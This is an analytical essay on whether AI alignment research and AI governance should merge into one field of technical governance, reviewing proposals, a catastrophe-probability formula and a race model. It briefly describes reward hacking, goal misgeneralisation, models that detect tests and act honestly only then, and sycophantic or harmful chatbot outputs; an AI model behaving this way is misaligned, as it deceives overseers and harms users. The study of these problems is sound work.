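# Joining AI governance and technical alignment into one field of technical governance

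## What alignment research and AI governance do, and how they became separate

Technical governance here means a single field combining alignment research and AI governance, though the phrase usually has a narrower meaning, technical work in the service of governance. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for them. AI governance consists of the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. These include laws and treaties, company policies, industry standards and the offices that apply them. Both fields are meant to lead to AI that benefits people, but people with different training have mostly worked on them in different places. The proposal to join them raises the question of whether this division of labour is sensible or an accident of history.

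### What each kind of work looks like

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, describes its aim as AI that behaves in line with human intentions and values, with more stress on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's objectives down line by line. They train the system against a measurable stand-in, which can differ from what they want. Sometimes a system scores well by doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) mentions a boat-racing program that collected its reward by driving in circles. Sometimes the reward is right, but the system learns a wrong goal that happened to fit everything it met in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In the video game CoinRun, when experimenters moved the coin away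 from the end of the level, trained agents often ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

One example of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 and which *Positive AI* (2023) cites as a successful example of technical alignment work. People compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then change the first model's behavior by training it further with the predictions as its reward. Ji and colleagues describe the method's known weaknesses: human judges are inconsistent, some tasks are too hard for them to judge, and more capable systems tend to exploit errors in the reward more.

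A rule in the European Union's AI Act is a fair example of governance. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) quotes its main articles. The rule is based on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. The law measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and treats it as a possible source of systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, attack it to find its weaknesses, and report serious incidents. A measured value at which duties like these begin is called a threshold.

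That rule governs the company, and the people who draft or apply it don't touch the model's parameters. In practice, it affects mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It has less effect on what happens after the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of this year's International AI Safety Report, identifies open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace.

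An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before a model is released, a regulator could require an evaluation for deception, which would have to show whether the model misleads the people who use or supervise it. Designing that evaluation is a difficult alignment problem. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press notice for the same report, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it means that a deceptive model could pass by being honest only during the test.

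Even a perfect test has no effect unless someone decides which models must be tested, what result counts as failure, and what happens to a developer whose model fails. Someone also has to run the test. If the developer runs it, outsiders must again take the company's word. The alternative is a third-party auditor, a body independent of the developer that examines its systems or practices. This project is hard to assign to either field, because a machine-learning researcher could get the test right but leave it without legal effect, and a lawyer could draft a tight obligation to pass a test that measures the wrong thing.

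### Different disciplines, employers and venues

The early governance researchers came largely from the social sciences. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2018 agenda, was a political scientist at Yale with a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's notice for one of his talks, says work on the governance problem needs "the full body of social science and policy expertise". In the agenda, Dafoe wanted the politics of AI studied by people who knew domestic politics, international relations and national security, and who could do historical case studies, statistical analysis or scenario planning.

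His chapter on safety instead covers adversarial attacks on image classifiers, agents that stay open to correction by a human overseer, and ways of visualising what the parts of a neural network encode. The employers he listed for this work were DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute also housed his own governance centre, so separate workplaces don't fully explain the split.

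The two fields also published differently. Alignment researchers followed machine learning's practice of publishing conference papers and preprints, usually with experiments. Governance researchers published institute reports, law and policy articles and blog posts, and much of their work was never published. *Advanced AI Governance*, a deliberately broad literature review, estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because a significant portion of the key work is unpublished. Someone trained on conference proceedings would have had trouble finding governance work.

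Dafoe separates safety, which concerns the technical questions of how people build AI, from governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. In a footnote, he adds that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work that beneficial AI requires. Under this scheme, the deception test has to go in one category or be split between the two.

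Some researchers in each field have instead, at some point, treated the other field as part of their own. Ji and colleagues make governance one of four areas of alignment, alongside learning from feedback, learning to cope with conditions unlike those of training, and assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is in fact aligned. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues, which found AI governance to be one of five clusters within the alignment literature. *Advanced AI Governance* does the reverse, including the alignment problem and the research field devoted to it among the technical unknowns that governance researchers need to chart. This is rather weak evidence that the two were ever one field, since even within the alignment literature Kirchner's group found governance writing in a cluster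 of its own.

### How the middle ground got its name

Work like the deception test existed before it had a name. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out one of the first systematic lists of it. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its 59 authors, including Dafoe, came from AI companies, universities, a chip manufacturer and security think tanks. The gap it identified was that outsiders could not check what developers told them. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but the principles were not binding, and a user, a regulator or a rival had few ways to find out whether a company kept to them. The report pointed out that air passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

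*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called for AI developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof. The paper recommended ten mechanisms to make more claims checkable. Four were institutional: third-party auditing, red-team exercises (in which testers act as attackers), bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. Three concerned software: audit trails, interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) and privacy-preserving machine learning. The other three concerned hardware and resources: secure chips, precise measurement of compute, and computing power for academics so that they could test industry's claims.

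Alignment researchers study interpretability to understand and correct models. Brundage and colleagues asked funders to support it "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing", which makes the same research a tool for people outside the company. They were tentative about auditing itself, and asked only for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. They could imagine auditors with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, audits carried out entirely within government, private expert firms, or internal audits whose results the company then publishes. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not be enough without oversight agencies.

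Mauricio Baker's *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a blog post for people choosing a career, describes a different gap. People who wanted to improve the course of AI tended to see two options, technical work on alignment or non-technical work on governance, so a hardware engineer interested in treaties had no obvious career path. Baker proposed a third option, "technical work in AI governance", which he defined as work that is technical or draws heavily on technical expertise, and that contributes mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed rather than by making progress on technical safety problems.

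Much of the post is about enforcement. An international agreement on AI achieves little if nobody can catch violators, and governments will not accept inspections that expose their secrets or cost too much. Engineers are therefore needed to develop acceptable ways of checking compliance. Baker's speculative examples include devices on network switches that identify very large training runs, chips that track how many computations they have performed, and instruments that find hidden data centres by their heat and electromagnetic signatures. Baker compares these to the broad range of equipment that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use to check compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Baker also lists work in information security, forecasting, technical standards, grantmaking and advice to policymakers, and asks technically skilled people to take it all up. By one estimate,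 only some 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing such work with large-scale risks in mind at the time.

Baker's second condition classifies work by its route to influence, not by its subject. The same deception test can be alignment research when a developer uses it to repair a model and technical work in AI governance when an inspector uses it to decide whether the model may be sold. A later update to the post added model evaluations and AI control (methods for overseeing and constraining systems that may not be trustworthy) to the list. Alignment researchers would claim both as their own, so the additions made the category more useful but its boundary less clear.

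Reuel and colleagues made this argument to machine-learning researchers in a 2024 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They argued that effective AI governance needs technical research and talent. They read policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found that the requirements often depended on technical tools that did not exist. The EU's AI Act calls for data sets with "appropriate statistical properties" to limit bias, but researchers have no generally accepted technical definition of fairness. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs, but when the paper was written there was no method for verifying that such a run was under way. Several jurisdictions also required evaluations for risks that nobody yet knew how to evaluate.

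They also lacked staff who understood the technology, and regulators without that understanding misjudge it. In the paper's example, engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully grasp the risks of the flight software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. The paper closes with requests that AI researchers give priority to the missing tools and work more closely with policymakers, whether by advising, sitting on standards bodies or taking government jobs.

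The label settled soon afterwards. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025), a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", which is now the definition in general use. Bucknall's usual example of why it matters is watermarking. Policymakers promoted hidden machine-readable marks in AI output while it was still uncertain whether anyone could build marks that resist deliberate removal. By July 2026, official agendas for safety research had also begun to put policy first. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research priorities by policy area before its technical chapters.

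"Technical governance" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the same talk, Bucknall uses it as a short form of his term for work that serves governance, which excludes most alignment research. The proposed single field, also called technical governance, is wider and would include alignment research.

### Dependence, coordination and merger

People who favour closer ties between alignment research and AI governance may be making any of three claims, and they do not always notice which.

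One claim is that alignment research and AI governance depend on each other, because results in one change what people in the other should do. Dafoe believed this even though he treated the two as mutually exclusive categories. He reasoned that if making an advanced system safe adds 1 to 10% to its development cost, ordinary incentives might well be enough. If safety more than doubles the cost and developers are racing, the governance problem becomes much harder and may call for extreme measures. Only technical research can show which of these situations we are in. But the two groups can depend on each other in this way with no contact beyond reading each other's results.

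Coordination is the proposal that the two groups should plan some of their work together. Bucknall describes how this would work for a compute threshold. Technical experts would draft several ways of counting training compute, each covering a different set of models. Policymakers would see the options, realise that they want to cover only a handful of models, and send the experts back to draft again. He admits that such an exchange is hard to set up. Still, both groups can keep their own employers, methods and journals. Reuel and colleagues draw a comparison with climate scientists, who inform governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change without becoming diplomats.

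A merger would go further than cooperation, creating one field with common training, venues and funders, and some shared idea of what good evidence looks like. None of the three founding texts proposes it. Brundage and colleagues wanted collaboration across sectors, and Baker wanted recruits for what the post calls a tiny sub-field. Reuel and colleagues come nearest with a call for "closer integration", but they mean integration between AI researchers and policymakers, and they call the disciplines involved "complementary fields". An advocate of merger can use all the evidence in these texts that each side needs the other, but must still show something harder, that cooperation between the two fields fails in ways a single field would fix.

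## The argument that each kind of work needs the other

Any case for merging alignment research and AI governance begins with the claim that each needs the other. The usual argument has three premises: someone will probably build AI systems far more capable than people, making those systems safe will take technical methods that don't exist yet, and those methods will protect nobody unless the relevant developers use them. If all three hold, alignment research without governance would probably leave good methods unused. Without alignment research, governments would probably ask for things that nobody knows how to do, as Reuel and colleagues found in existing policies. But each premise has informed critics, and how much of the argument remains depends on which premise they reject.

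### Substitutes and complements

In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe discussed two problems posed by superintelligence, meaning AI with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans. One is making it safe, and the other is managing the competition to build it, because developers who think the winner takes everything have a strong incentive to cut corners.

Dafoe thinks work on one problem can sometimes substitute for work on the other. Progress in managing competition lowers the burden on safety research, and vice versa. Developers who aren't racing can use a safety method even if it is slow and expensive, and a quick, cheap method makes a race less dangerous. At other times, progress on one problem makes work on the other more valuable. A better understanding of how developers compete could help safety researchers choose what to work on. Technical advances in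 verification (checking a claim without trusting whoever makes it) could make it easier for countries to coordinate.

Where the two kinds of work are substitutes, funders and researchers can reasonably back whichever takes fewer resources and ignore the other. Neglecting one wastes some of the money and effort put into the other where they are complements. Dafoe did not say which relation is more common.

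### Two routes to safety

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, described this dependence more precisely in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field post. He wrote that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate practices for building it and make sure the relevant parties follow them. He thinks all three are very hard.

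Byrnes did not write a formula, but his claim translates into one:

P = a + (1 − a)bc

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and a is the probability that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If somebody does build it, b is the probability that adequate safety methods exist in time. If they exist, c is the probability that the developers who matter follow them.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With a = 0.1 and b = c = 0.3, P is 0.181. Doubling either b or c alone raises P to 0.262, and doubling both raises it to 0.424. The joint gain of 0.243 is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 0.162, because a better method is worth more when more developers use it. This makes b and c complements in Dafoe's sense.

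The relation between a and b is different because each percentage point added to b adds (1 − a)c points to P, so alignment research loses value as a approaches 1. At a = 0.9, doubling b adds only 0.009, a ninth of what it added before. "Governance" therefore covers two activities that relate to alignment research in opposite ways. A permanent and effective ban on superintelligence would substitute for alignment research, whereas rules that make developers use safe methods are worthless without it. The dependence argument gives someone who puts all their hope in a permanent ban little reason to value alignment research.

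The formula requires few assumptions, since b and c are conditional probabilities and the rest is arithmetic. But doubling b while holding a and c fixed is questionable because it treats the three as independent, and they probably aren't. Researchers who find better methods often find cheaper ones too, and developers are more likely to use a cheap method. If doubling b also raised c from 0.3 to 0.4, P would be 0.316 instead of 0.262.

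*You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a different link between governance and alignment. It argues that unsafe superintelligence is vastly easier to build than the controlled kind and lies on the same technical path. A team working towards a safe system would therefore learn how to build an unsafe one first, and someone who left the team or read its papers could then build it. The post concludes that an enforced global ban has to come before any such project. If that is right, b and c both depend on governance that is already in place. The formula has no separate term for a temporary ban, because a covers only the case where nobody ever builds superintelligence. A temporary ban would have to work by raising b and c.

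One commenter on the post thought the world could survive some unsafe superintelligence if safe systems had most of the computing power. Others answered that attack may be much easier than defence, so a system with little compute could still do enormous damage, for instance by helping someone release smallpox. How demanding c is depends on who is right. If the commenter is right, governance has to reach only the few developers with the most compute, but otherwise it may have to reach everyone.

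Some people also think that if researchers could make a superintelligence do what they intended, little governance would be needed, because most researchers are decent and would use it well. But the researchers may not be the ones who decide how it is used. Physicists built the hydrogen bomb, for example, and had little say in what governments did with it.

### Is alignment the missing part?

Byrnes was replying to Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), which disputes the premise that a lack of better technical methods is what holds back AI safety. Casper, a machine-learning researcher who works on safeguards, was criticizing his own field. He argued that alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe results from systemic effects (harms that emerge from interactions among many systems and institutions, with no single culprit) and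 the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. Powerful technologies have tended to spread, and once AI does, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

Casper's main analogy is nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved the problem of making it do what its users want, since they can reliably build reactors that produce electricity and warheads that destroy cities. But the world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. He concluded that people in AI safety should give priority to government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

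Byrnes denied that alignment researchers generally believe their work is sufficient, citing both what they say and what they do. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had left technical alignment for governance. He also thought Casper was confusing the claim that alignment is not enough with the claim that it is not needed. He argued that people should not stop inventing good practices just because others may ignore them.

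Casper replied that he did not think further progress in alignment was necessary for safety. He thought it more likely than not that researchers were already good enough at it. So the two agree that c is low and disagree about b. If b is already close to 1, raising it further would gain little, and almost all the remaining value is in raising c. Byrnes expects future systems to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder, which would make b far lower.

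Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected on other grounds. He argued that if people manage to align or control very powerful AI, the problem of building institutions changes completely, because smarter agents can solve most coordination problems. He expects a critical period of a few decades at most, not an endless struggle. Casper suspected that this view relied on normal institutions losing control to some small regime, which he thinks unlikely. Habryka said it didn't. He expects institutions to change as they did with the spread of democracy and the internet, and cares only whether the changed institutions make good decisions. On his view, success in alignment raises c, perhaps by a lot, so he also rejects independence. But people would have to govern the first such systems before those systems could help with governance, and Habryka's argument is less reassuring about that period.

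Casper went further in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk. He cited three recent failures. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became so sycophantic that it sometimes encouraged suicidal users, and xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Around the end of that year Grok also let people make undressed images of others without their consent. Casper said that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the causes of the first two failures well enough to prevent them, and that the third resulted from what the company permitted. He guesses that for every catastrophe caused by a responsible developer's honest mistake, 10 or 100 will come from people who ignored good practice or meant harm.

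His longer example is about image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, filters on user requests, and access only through its own servers. Casper has studied sexual deepfakes and says he has never found evidence of a community using DALL-E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion, a system of similar quality that anyone could download, came out in August 2022. Its training data came from the internet and included a lot of pornography. People made many tools and guides for open models like it, and DALL-E 2's safeguards made very little difference to the total amount of abuse.

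This is good evidence that one safe product doesn't make a technology safe when an unsafe rival can appear four months later. It is weaker evidence that existing alignment methods are adequate, because those methods worked on systems much less capable than people, and the companies could repair their mistakes afterwards. Shapira, who expects no second try with a superintelligence, pressed Casper on this. Casper answered that even then the disaster would probably come from someone who hadn't used the available precautions.

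Casper also argued that alignment research can be harmful. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because people used engines more when they were cheaper to run. In the same way, Casper thinks, if each powerful system becomes less risky to build, companies may build so many more that the total risk rises. He said he would probably press a button that stopped research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. He makes an exception for research on removing dangerous capabilities from models, which he does himself.

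With the illustrative numbers, for example, if doubling b makes developers confident enough to remove the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, P falls slightly from 0.181 to 0.18, so the technical progress has not raised P. The result depends on how strongly developers respond to lower risk. Casper finds a strong response plausible but gave no measurement of it. Without one, the argument is more a reason to watch for the effect than to stop the research.

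### Why developers may leave safety methods unused

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

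A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. It doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. µ determines how much capability counts in the race. If µ is low, a team can greatly improve its position by skimping on safety.

Every team in this model already knows how to be perfectly safe, because it can choose s = 1. In Byrnes's terms, b is 1 and the outcome depends only on c.

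In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, because it gets s rather than s(1 − e). But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, every team chooses s = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60% even though a perfect safety method was available to all of them.

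The model has two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which all teams know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas, for four sets of values.

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
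| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, while adding teams makes it more dangerous in most conditions. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race produces a dangerous winner. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether the race is close. The last row is a partial exception, because public information is safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, but knowing nothing is still safest.

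That result concerns only information about capability, so it seems to be a problem for only some of the disclosure that makes up much of governance. In the model, no team can check a rival's precautions, and there is no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams leave the equilibrium, and these would be far easier to keep if each team could confirm that the others were being careful. Publishing how close each developer is to a breakthrough could therefore have the opposite effect from verifying its precautions, even though people would call both transparency. Designing a check that reveals a developer's precautions without revealing its progress is a rather difficult technical problem.

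The model also assumes that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader suggested that teams might need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. Current products provide some evidence for this. Training with human feedback, an alignment technique, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 much more useful than GPT-3. Developers don't need a rule to make them use a method they already want for commercial reasons.

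David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks this optimism overlooks the main trade-offs. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he says that many trade-offs concern assurance, which means knowing that a system is safe and not just making it behave well. Keeping a person in the loop is one example. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI that feeds its output straight back into its own development needs no such delay. Developers therefore give up more speed by staying careful as systems get faster.

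Krueger calls a related problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, but it still makes mistakes and its developers still don't understand how it works. They then have a huge incentive to deploy a system that nobody should trust. The developer gets the money while everyone shares the risk of extinction, so a developer may accept a risk that the public wouldn't. In Krueger's example, someone could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He says that he would like to think he'd refuse, but that if many people face such offers, some will accept.

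The ditch implies that some progress in alignment might make the world less safe before further progress makes it safer, and that governance would have to hold back deployment in between. Like Casper's version of the Jevons argument, this is a hypothesis about incentives that nobody has measured. It is more specific, though, because it predicts that the danger is greatest at intermediate levels of alignment.

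### Technology that makes governance possible

In the race model, governance has to ensure that existing safety methods are used. Krueger thinks people in AI safety should do much more technical work to help with this, because almost all the technical work they discuss is about making systems behave well. He adds that researchers who study fairness and AI ethics already have relevant expertise, but that few people in AI safety understand that community well.

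Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI evaluation organisation Transluce, has made the fullest case for such work. Like Baker, he wants technically skilled people to look beyond alignment research and politics. He argues that company leaders, under commercial pressure, set the priorities for safety work inside the development process, and that technical people who move into politics give up their main advantage and compete with experienced operators. He recommends building technology that changes what regulators can see and how much good behaviour costs. He thinks this is where people with strong technical skills can have the most impact.

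Most of his evidence comes from other industries. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane for years, until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU has moved to satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Fuel-economy rules for American cars depended on the chassis dynamometer, which simulates road resistance so that a regulator can repeat the same measurement on any car.

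Pasteurisation is his example of falling cost. Subsidised milk depots first showed there was a market for safe milk. Commercial investment then made it cheaper. Typhoid outbreaks fell significantly when governments made pasteurisation mandatory.

The AI equivalents he proposes include standard evaluations that give comparable results across developers, public measurements of traits like sycophancy and deception, and ways to audit a model without exposing the company's secrets. He also wants evaluations to need much less expert labour. A single suite of tests for AI agents can take person-months, which is far too much for routine oversight.

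The methane example applies least well to AI. Satellites measure a gas whose harm scientists understand, and Steinhardt concedes that AI has no target as obvious as carbon dioxide, for which the causal chain from emissions to warming was clear. Models that can tell when they are being tested may also behave differently during tests, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring methane and that Steinhardt doesn't discuss in connection with these cases.

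The dynamometer is a closer match, because a regulator who wants to compare developers also needs a test that anyone can repeat. But a dynamometer measures fuel economy, which is roughly what drivers and regulators care about, whereas a score on a deception test is only a sign of how a model will behave outside the test.

Steinhardt's example of pasteurisation also suggests that technology for governance cannot replace alignment research. Heating milk kills the bacteria, but a cheap evaluation would only find a fault in a model, as a test for contaminated milk finds bacteria without removing them. The AI counterpart of pasteurisation would be a cheap alignment method that works on every system that needs it. Milk producers also had to obey a law in the end, although by then the technology was cheap enough to make the law easy to accept.

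Steinhardt's cases are all successes, which makes it hard to tell how often measurement leads to action. Krueger draws a more pessimistic lesson from climate change, which governments have not solved despite what he counts as roughly 40 years of scientific agreement about the problem. Steinhardt could answer that cheap wind and solar power did what decades of measurement had not. But governments can also help create technology by funding or requiring it, so policy and technology influence each other. Steinhardt believes that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the tools. If he is right, better tools should produce results fairly quickly, but if the will is missing, they may only measure the problem more precisely.

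### Needing each other without merging

In Byrnes's formula, P rises when b and c rise, whoever raises them, so the two fields could stay apart.

Byrnes divides the labour among several groups in his own analogy. Some laboratories study viruses that could start a pandemic, and he thinks their precautions are sometimes inadequate. He wants one group to invent better containment technology and make it cheap and easy to use, a second to press laboratories to use it, a third to argue that nobody should do the most dangerous research, and a fourth to work against bioterrorists. The groups all depend on one another, but he sees no need for them to belong to one profession.

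Dafoe also stopped short of proposing that the fields merge. He wanted them to be "in conversation with each other", and compared the community he hoped for to a metropolis with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking. That comparison allows for many professions within one community.

Steinhardt's remark that measurement and evaluation work needs "a rare combination of technical skill and governance sensibility" is the closest thing to an argument for merger in this literature. It is a good reason to train some people in both and to create jobs for them. It does not easily apply to a researcher who studies how models acquire wrong goals, or to a diplomat negotiating a treaty, who may each do better as specialists. Some of the people involved also disagree about whether the other kind of work helps at all. Casper, for example, would like to stop some of the research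 that a merged field would presumably have to fund.

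## What a single field would include

Which work a merged field includes would affect what it funds and whom it trains. Researchers have drawn the boundary between governance and alignment in incompatible ways. Some place certain technical work inside governance and leave most alignment research outside. Others count governance as part of alignment, or treat alignment as a governance problem from the start. An international research agenda published in July 2026 lists shared problems but does not describe the people working on them as one field. Nobody wrote any of these as a plan for a merger, but anyone planning one would have to choose among them or draw a new boundary.

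### Technical work inside governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024, revised 2025) is the most detailed survey of technical AI governance so far. It contains the definition of the field that is now standard, and in it, "technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. Technical AI governance is therefore the part of AI governance that needs skills in those fields, while other parts need law, economics, politics or philosophy.

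According to the paper, such work can help in three ways. First, it can identify a need for action. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can better predict how serious deepfakes will become, which can give lawmakers a reason to act. Second, it can inform a choice between policies, such as whether developers should register their models or disclose facts about them, when the better option depends on technical details. Third, it can improve the options themselves. If auditors could reliably test a model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, they could examine models more thoroughly from outside, and regulators could better enforce safety requirements.

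The paper arranges its open problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities, or things people need to be able to do to govern AI. The columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). Assessment, access, verification and security apply to each target separately, while operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four. The paper includes 101 example research questions.

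Assessment means finding out what a system can do and what effects it has. The deception test belongs here, and the paper explains why it is hard to trust. If a model doesn't deceive anyone during a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on how harmful a model could be. The paper suggests also studying the model's internal workings, though hardly anyone had tried this in practice when it was written. It also suggests checking the tests themselves on "model organisms", small models that researchers build with a known flaw that a good test should find. But this probably won't help with traits that only the most capable models have.

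Access means letting outsiders examine a system. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with "white-box" access can also see the model's parameters. Casper and others argue that black-box evaluations can give misleading results. But companies have some reason to fear that giving auditors more access could help someone copy their products, because researchers have worked out facts about the internal structure of commercial models just from the scores the models assign to possible next words.

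Verification means checking whether a claim is true. In the paper's example, discovering what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, and checking the developer's statement that it used a particular data set is verification. Chip locations also need verification. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips, but according to the paper, nobody could tell where a chip was once it had left the country. One proposal is to check a chip's location by timing the signals between it and a network of trusted servers.

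Security covers protection against theft, tampering and misuse. People can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, often with only a small amount of data. One open question in the paper is whether developers could release models that resist harmful retraining but still allow the harmless kind. Some methods are meant to make harmful retraining require so much compute that few people could do it, but when the paper was written, nobody had established how well these methods work.

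Operationalisation means translating a goal into a requirement that someone can apply. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is an attempt at this, but a small model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one. Developers also build modern systems through several rounds of training and data preparation, and it is unclear which of these should count towards the total compute.

Ecosystem monitoring means tracking AI development and its effects as a whole. The OECD and the Partnership on AI both keep databases of AI incidents, but these databases rely on news articles, so they probably miss many incidents. They also leave out details such as which safeguards were in place, making it difficult to work out what went wrong.

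These capacities can conflict. Giving outsiders broad access to a model may make it less secure, and hardware that reveals large secret training runs could also help a government spy on ordinary users. The paper does not assume that anyone will adopt every tool it describes. It also says that answering all its questions would not solve AI governance, since some problems are mainly political, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it.

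### Where that map excludes alignment research

Reuel and colleagues leave out technical work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, though in a footnote they make an exception for safety work that supports governance. They also leave out governments' own use of AI and the use of AI to defend against harms from other AI.

They draw a fine line on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. They treat making the model harder to fool as a separate area of research. Detecting an attack while people are using the model counts as technical AI governance, because a provider can then block the output, and policymakers can use a record of attacks to see how common they are. The same engineer could easily do both. They concede that security is one of the areas closest to AI safety, and that many of its topics could be classified as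 safety instead.

Like Baker, they sort work by its purpose. This is practical because it gives technical people who want to help regulators a list of problems without claiming the whole of an existing field. But an engineer who makes an open-weight model harder to abuse has also made it safer, in the ordinary sense of the word. They include this work because it would give policymakers the option of allowing open release with less risk of misuse.

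The same reasoning would justify including a lot of alignment research. For instance, if scalable oversight let people reliably supervise systems more capable than themselves, a regulator could permit systems that it would otherwise have to ban. Scalable oversight would then support governance in much the same way as tamper-resistant models do. The exception could therefore cover most of what the exclusion is meant to keep out, and only the authors' judgment prevents this.

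With the exclusion, the map has little room for training on human feedback to make models behave well, or for research on how models acquire wrong goals. A field with these boundaries would be a larger version of the one Baker wanted to recruit for, and alignment research would continue alongside it.

### Governance inside alignment

Ji and colleagues treat alignment as the larger field and governance as one of its four areas. They divide these areas between forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment, which aims to make a system aligned through training, contains the two areas about learning, one of which, learning from feedback, includes scalable oversight. Backward alignment contains assurance, which includes safety evaluations and interpretability, and governance by governments, companies and third parties.

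The survey calls the whole arrangement the alignment cycle, and the deception test fits it well. Training produces a model, the test produces evidence about it, and someone with authority decides what happens next. If the model fails, it can go back for more training. Reuel and colleagues would have to separate the test from the training that follows it, but in the alignment cycle both are steps in one process.

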